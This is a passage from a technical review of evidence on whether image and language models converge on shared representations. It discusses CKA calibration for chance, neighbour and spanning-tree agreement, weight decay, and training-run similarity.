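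There may be more than one simplest solution, as with the equivalent frequencies. The preference for the simplest solution also depends on the training procedure. Shi and colleagues demonstrate this with a linear autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input through two linear layers. In a small case, the input is two uncorrelated numbers with equal spread. The first layer multiplies number $i$ by $e_i$, and the second multiplies the result by $w_i$. Reconstruction is perfect whenever $e_iw_i=1$, so the data don't determine $e_i$, however many examples there are.

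The initial weights determine $e_i$. If the loss $L$ depends only on the product $e_iw_i$, gradient descent with very small steps changes $e_i$ at the rate $-L'w_i$ and $w_i$ at the rate $-L'e_i$. The difference $c_i = e_i^2-w_i^2$ then never changes. Substituting $w_i=1/e_i$ gives the final value

$$e_i^2 = \frac{c_i+\sqrt{c_i^2+4}}{2}$$

Suppose one run starts with $c=(1.5,-1.5)$ and another with $c=(-1.5,1.5)$. The first ends with $e^2=(2,0.5)$ and the second with $e^2=(0.5,2)$. Both reproduce every input perfectly, but the CKA between their hidden layers is only 0.47. Weight decay removes this difference by penalising $e_i^2+w_i^2$, which is smallest at $e_i^2=1$ when $e_iw_i=1$. With a weak penalty, both runs therefore end near $e^2=(1,1)$, and their CKA is close to 1.

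Large networks are often trained with explicit penalties, which partly supports the premise. In the example, though, the agreement comes from the penalty, not the number of weights. The claim that the preference for simplicity grows with size needs separate evidence.

### Why images and text could agree

The three premises don't say which representation networks would converge to. Huh and colleagues give one candidate, based on how often things occur together. Contrastive learning trains a network to distinguish observations that occur close together from unrelated ones. Under idealised conditions, the dot product between two representations becomes

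$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a\mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c$$

where $P$ describes which observations occur near each other and $c$ is a constant. If two events occur together four times as often as chance would predict, the logarithm is about 1.39.

If every event in the world produced exactly one image and one caption, any two images would occur together exactly as often as their captions. An image network and a language network trained in this way would then have the same dot products up to a constant, and therefore the same distances.

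Real data don't meet this condition. "A dog on a beach" describes many photographs, and, as Huh and colleagues point out, no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the amount of information two networks' inputs share limits how closely the networks can agree. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions increased the overlap between language and image models.

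### Scores that rise with network size

A rising similarity score is evidence of convergence only if larger networks wouldn't get higher scores by chance. Gröger and colleagues identify two reasons why they would. The first is width. If one shuffles the inputs of one network, so that each image has a random caption, the average CKA is not zero. Shi and colleagues give it as

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{d_Ad_B}}{m-1}$$

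where $m$ is the number of inputs and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the effective dimensions of the two layers, measured by how evenly the variance is spread over directions. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers score about 0.02 if both have an effective dimension of 20, and about 0.20 if both have 200. For neighbour overlap the chance level depends only on the number of neighbours and inputs, so wider layers have no such advantage.

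The second reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of the inputs many times and repeat the whole search over layers each time. The threshold $\tau$ is usually the score that only 5 per cent of the results exceed. The calibrated score is

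$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia items as Huh and colleagues. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the ranking of the language models by capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends mainly on short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

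Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge to shared local neighbourhoods. Evidence for this claim is compatible with the Platonic hypothesis but doesn't establish it.

### Close neighbours and distant ones

Ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs are about 1 per cent of the set, which is not very local. If only a few of the images show cars, a car's ten nearest neighbours may include lorries and trains because nothing closer is available. In a collection of millions, the ten nearest neighbours might be cars photographed from the same angle in an image model, but captions that name the same make of car in a language model.

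*Back into Plato's Cave* tests whether the agreement holds in larger collections. For the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap of single nearest neighbours fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Using more items therefore does not automatically cause such a fall, although the largest collection also came from a different source.

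The overlap between images and text was stable as the collection grew if the number of neighbours stayed at 1 per cent of it. Likewise, the trend with language-model strength disappeared among a million Wikipedia items with ten neighbours and returned with 10,000, or 1 per cent. The trend that Huh and colleagues reported and Gröger and colleagues confirmed thus concerns broad groupings of inputs.

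The trend also weakens for newer models. *Plato's Cave* tested 55 language models, fitted a line to the older ones, and extended it to the newer ones, which were stronger than Llama 3 70B on at least one benchmark. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than their average overlap did. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction. Using the same image model throughout could limit the overlap, but the result was similar with larger versions of DINOv2.

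Another experiment used ImageNet photographs and captions of up to 500 words. More detailed captions raised the agreement between image and language models, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. CKA reached 83 to 92 per cent of the level found between image models, while the rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances reached only 51 to 58 per cent. The team concludes that images and text share coarse structure but differ in fine structure.

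The evidence for that contrast is mixed. Keeping only the three strongest dimensions of each representation raised the rank correlation from 0.55 to 0.75, as expected if the agreement is coarse. But relative to the agreement between image models, agreement was no worse within classes than between them. Within single ImageNet classes, the correlation reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level between image models. Between class averages, it was 0.79, about 84 per cent of the lowest value for two image models.

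### Shared links and shared distances

Unlike CKA, which compares the whole set of inputs, neighbour overlap considers only nearby inputs and ignores exact distances. Either difference could explain why its trend survived calibration. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) varied the two properties separately.

To compare models across the whole set of inputs, they used the minimum spanning tree, which joins all the inputs with the smallest total length of links. A tree for 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links, some of which connect distant groups. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. On the 204 model pairs, this score also rose with model size after calibration, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968.

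They then gave each shared link, or each shared pair of neighbours, a weight that depends on how well the two models agree on its length:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X-\log d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the distances in the two models, scaled to a common range, and $\tau$ is now a tolerance. If one distance is 10 per cent longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 at a tolerance of 1, 0.39 at 0.1 and less than 0.0001 at 0.01.

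| Tolerance | Neighbour score kept | Spanning-tree score kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter tolerance has to lower the score, so the fall is weak evidence about convergence. The increase with model size also flattened, for both neighbours and trees, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs belong together, both locally and across the whole set, and much less on distances. At strict tolerances, however, the score depends on a few nearly equal distances, and the extra noise could hide part of a trend.

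### Ordering the criteria by strength

Shi and colleagues reconcile these studies by ranking the tests by strength. The strongest test requires all distances to be equal in both models. Models that pass it also have distances that are equal up to a common scale, which gives a CKA of 1. Distances that are equal up to a common scale have the same order from shortest to longest, and models with the same order have the same neighbours and the same spanning tree. Two models can have the same neighbours without having the same tree, and vice versa.

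The ideal networks in Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument would pass the strongest test, but the evidence for real networks comes from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest tests.

The ordering also changes how to interpret the spanning-tree result. If all distances differ, the tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links shared by image and language models. The trend in You and colleagues' global score may therefore be largely a trend in nearest neighbours. Nearly all pairs of models also shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number increased with model size.

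Calibration could remove the CKA trend because its threshold follows the highest chance level of any pair of layers, which rises with effective dimension. For example, if the highest raw CKA rises from 0.30 to 0.40 as the language model grows, but the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.25, the calibrated score falls from 0.22 to 0.20.

They calculated the trend, the rank correlation between score and language-model size, in four families of models.

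| Family | CKA trend before calibration | CKA trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Pythia was the only family whose raw score grew faster than the highest chance level, and the only one that kept its trend. When Shi and colleagues compared layers chosen in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. The loss of trend that Gröger and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence against global convergence. The new trends are not strong evidence for it either, since LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three model sizes each.

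Even neighbour overlap depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values before scaling each activation vector to length 1. With this cut-off, the size trends in the middle layers of BLOOMZ were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, after the chance level was subtracted. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92. This result covers only one model family at one depth, but it shows that a few very large activations can reverse a trend.

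Shi and colleagues explain the collapse in larger collections much as the *Plato's Cave* team does. When the number of neighbours is fixed, adding inputs shrinks each neighbourhood, so the score depends on shorter distances. Shi and colleagues measured the effect on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. Doubling the set halves the overlap expected by chance. It lowered the measured overlap of ten neighbours by about 33 per cent between image and language models and 14 per cent between two image models, but by less than 1 per cent between two Pythia models of 410 million weights trained from different seeds.

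A change of scale therefore explains why the score can fall, but the fall still counts against the Platonic hypothesis, because two identical representations would agree at every scale. Shi and colleagues also tested whether image and language models put all distances in the same order but stretch them differently. Allowing any such stretching explained at most about 0.1 per cent more of the discrepancy than a straight-line fit did in the typical pair. Most of the remaining disagreement must therefore lie in the order of the distances as well as their size.

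### Agreement between separate runs

Shi and colleagues used theory about separate training runs to test more directly why representations agree. They proved that the pattern in the two-number autoencoder holds for linear autoencoders generally. Gradient descent in very small steps preserves differences between runs that come from their initial weights, however much data there is, while weight decay leads to the same distances in every run. They preregistered predictions and tested them with training sets of different sizes. Without weight decay, no pair of autoencoders agreed closely on neighbours, distances or CKA, even in the limit of unlimited data. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably when trained on at least 4,096 examples.

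A second theorem concerns networks with different training objectives. Shi and colleagues compared two forms of contrastive learning, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss, in an idealised model with a finite number of possible inputs. As the training data grow, the two networks learn the same order of distances but not the same distances. If $D$ is the squared distance between two inputs in the first network, the squared distance in the second is

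$$2\left(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

where $t$ is a constant called the temperature. With $t=0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. The two networks therefore have the same neighbours and spanning trees, but their CKA stays below 1. In simulations, none of 96 pairs agreed on the full order of distances among eight inputs with up to about 270 million examples, and 94 agreed with about 17 billion.

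Several of the predictions failed when Shi and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-5m, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They had predicted that runs without weight decay would not agree reliably on neighbours, but with 250,000 images all 96 pairs agreed. They had also expected very small initial weights to work about as well as weight decay, but the small weights worked less well. The prediction about objectives failed more clearly. With 500,000 images, all 64 pairs of InfoNCE and spectral networks disagreed even on neighbours. The theorem implies that stretching the distances would remove all the disagreement left by a straight-line fit, but it removed only 15 per cent.

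Weight decay still had its effect with 250,000 images, as all 96 pairs trained with it agreed on both distances and neighbours. These results bear on two of Huh and colleagues' premises, because a penalty on large weights removed the differences in the autoencoder that remained with more data. None of the experiments tested the premise about capacity, because they varied the training procedure, the objective and the amount of data but not the size of the network.

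### Size when only the seed differs

Early studies of networks that differ only in their seeds found more similarity among larger ones. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) reported that wide image classifiers converge to more similar solutions than narrow ones. Kornblith and colleagues found the same with CKA in 2019.

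Both results came before calibration was common. Width can raise the CKA score of unrelated layers, as the formula for chance CKA shows, and scores based on CCA become meaningless when a layer has as many neurons as there are inputs. Chance CKA falls as the number of inputs grows. With an effective dimension of 100 in both layers, it is about 0.1 for 1,024 inputs and 0.01 for 10,000. The early findings may be right, but they need repeating with a correction for chance.

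Newer evidence points in the same direction but comes from different measurements. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of larger Pythia models reconverged faster, but they did not compare internal representations. Kwok and colleagues' experiments suggest that greater width makes training less sensitive to small changes, though they varied width and depth together. The stable neighbour overlap between Pythia runs was measured at only one model size, so it shows that runs can agree on close neighbours but not that larger models agree more.

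PolyPythias would allow a proper test, since it includes models trained from ten seeds at each of five sizes. Researchers could compare all the models at the same relative depth, use a form of CKA that corrects for chance similarity, and measure neighbour overlap at several scales. They would also have to match individual features, because rotating a representation changes neither neighbours nor distances. Larger networks could therefore have more similar neighbourhoods while their features remain just as hard to match as those of smaller networks.

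### Longer training

Longer training can make networks' representations more alike even if the number of weights stays the same. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict what happens next in a simulated environment, such as a maze or a table with a rope. Each network received its images through one of several fixed image models and predicted that model's features for the next frame.

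They measured neighbour overlap with one reference network at several points during ten epochs of training. For two of the image models, SigLIP and MAE, the overlap generally rose. It was often lower at the prediction network's first epoch than for the fixed image features the network took as input, but then recovered, so the network had not simply copied a similarity already present in those features. With ResNet, a convolutional image model, the overlap stayed low.

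Later checkpoints, at around 20, 30 and 50 epochs, kept the same broad ranking, but overlap did not rise steadily. Overlap was measured against a network trained for ten epochs, so the early rise could partly reflect the other networks reaching the same stage of training. Language models' predictions did not converge steadily either, but went through the four phases that Fehlauer and colleagues found.

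### The form of convergence with the best support

The best-supported claim is that more capable language models are more similar to image models in which inputs they place in the same broad neighbourhood. This trend remains after correcting for width and depth, but it levels off for recent models on several benchmarks and can reverse when researchers prepare the activations differently. The published models being compared also differ in more than their number of weights, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of size.

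It is still unclear whether larger networks converge on the distances between inputs across the whole set, because the trend in CKA depends on which layers researchers compare and how they correct for chance. Current image and language models still differ greatly in which inputs they place close together. Among networks that differ only in their seeds, early evidence suggests that wider ones are more similar, but we don't yet know whether larger networks also learn more of the same individual features.
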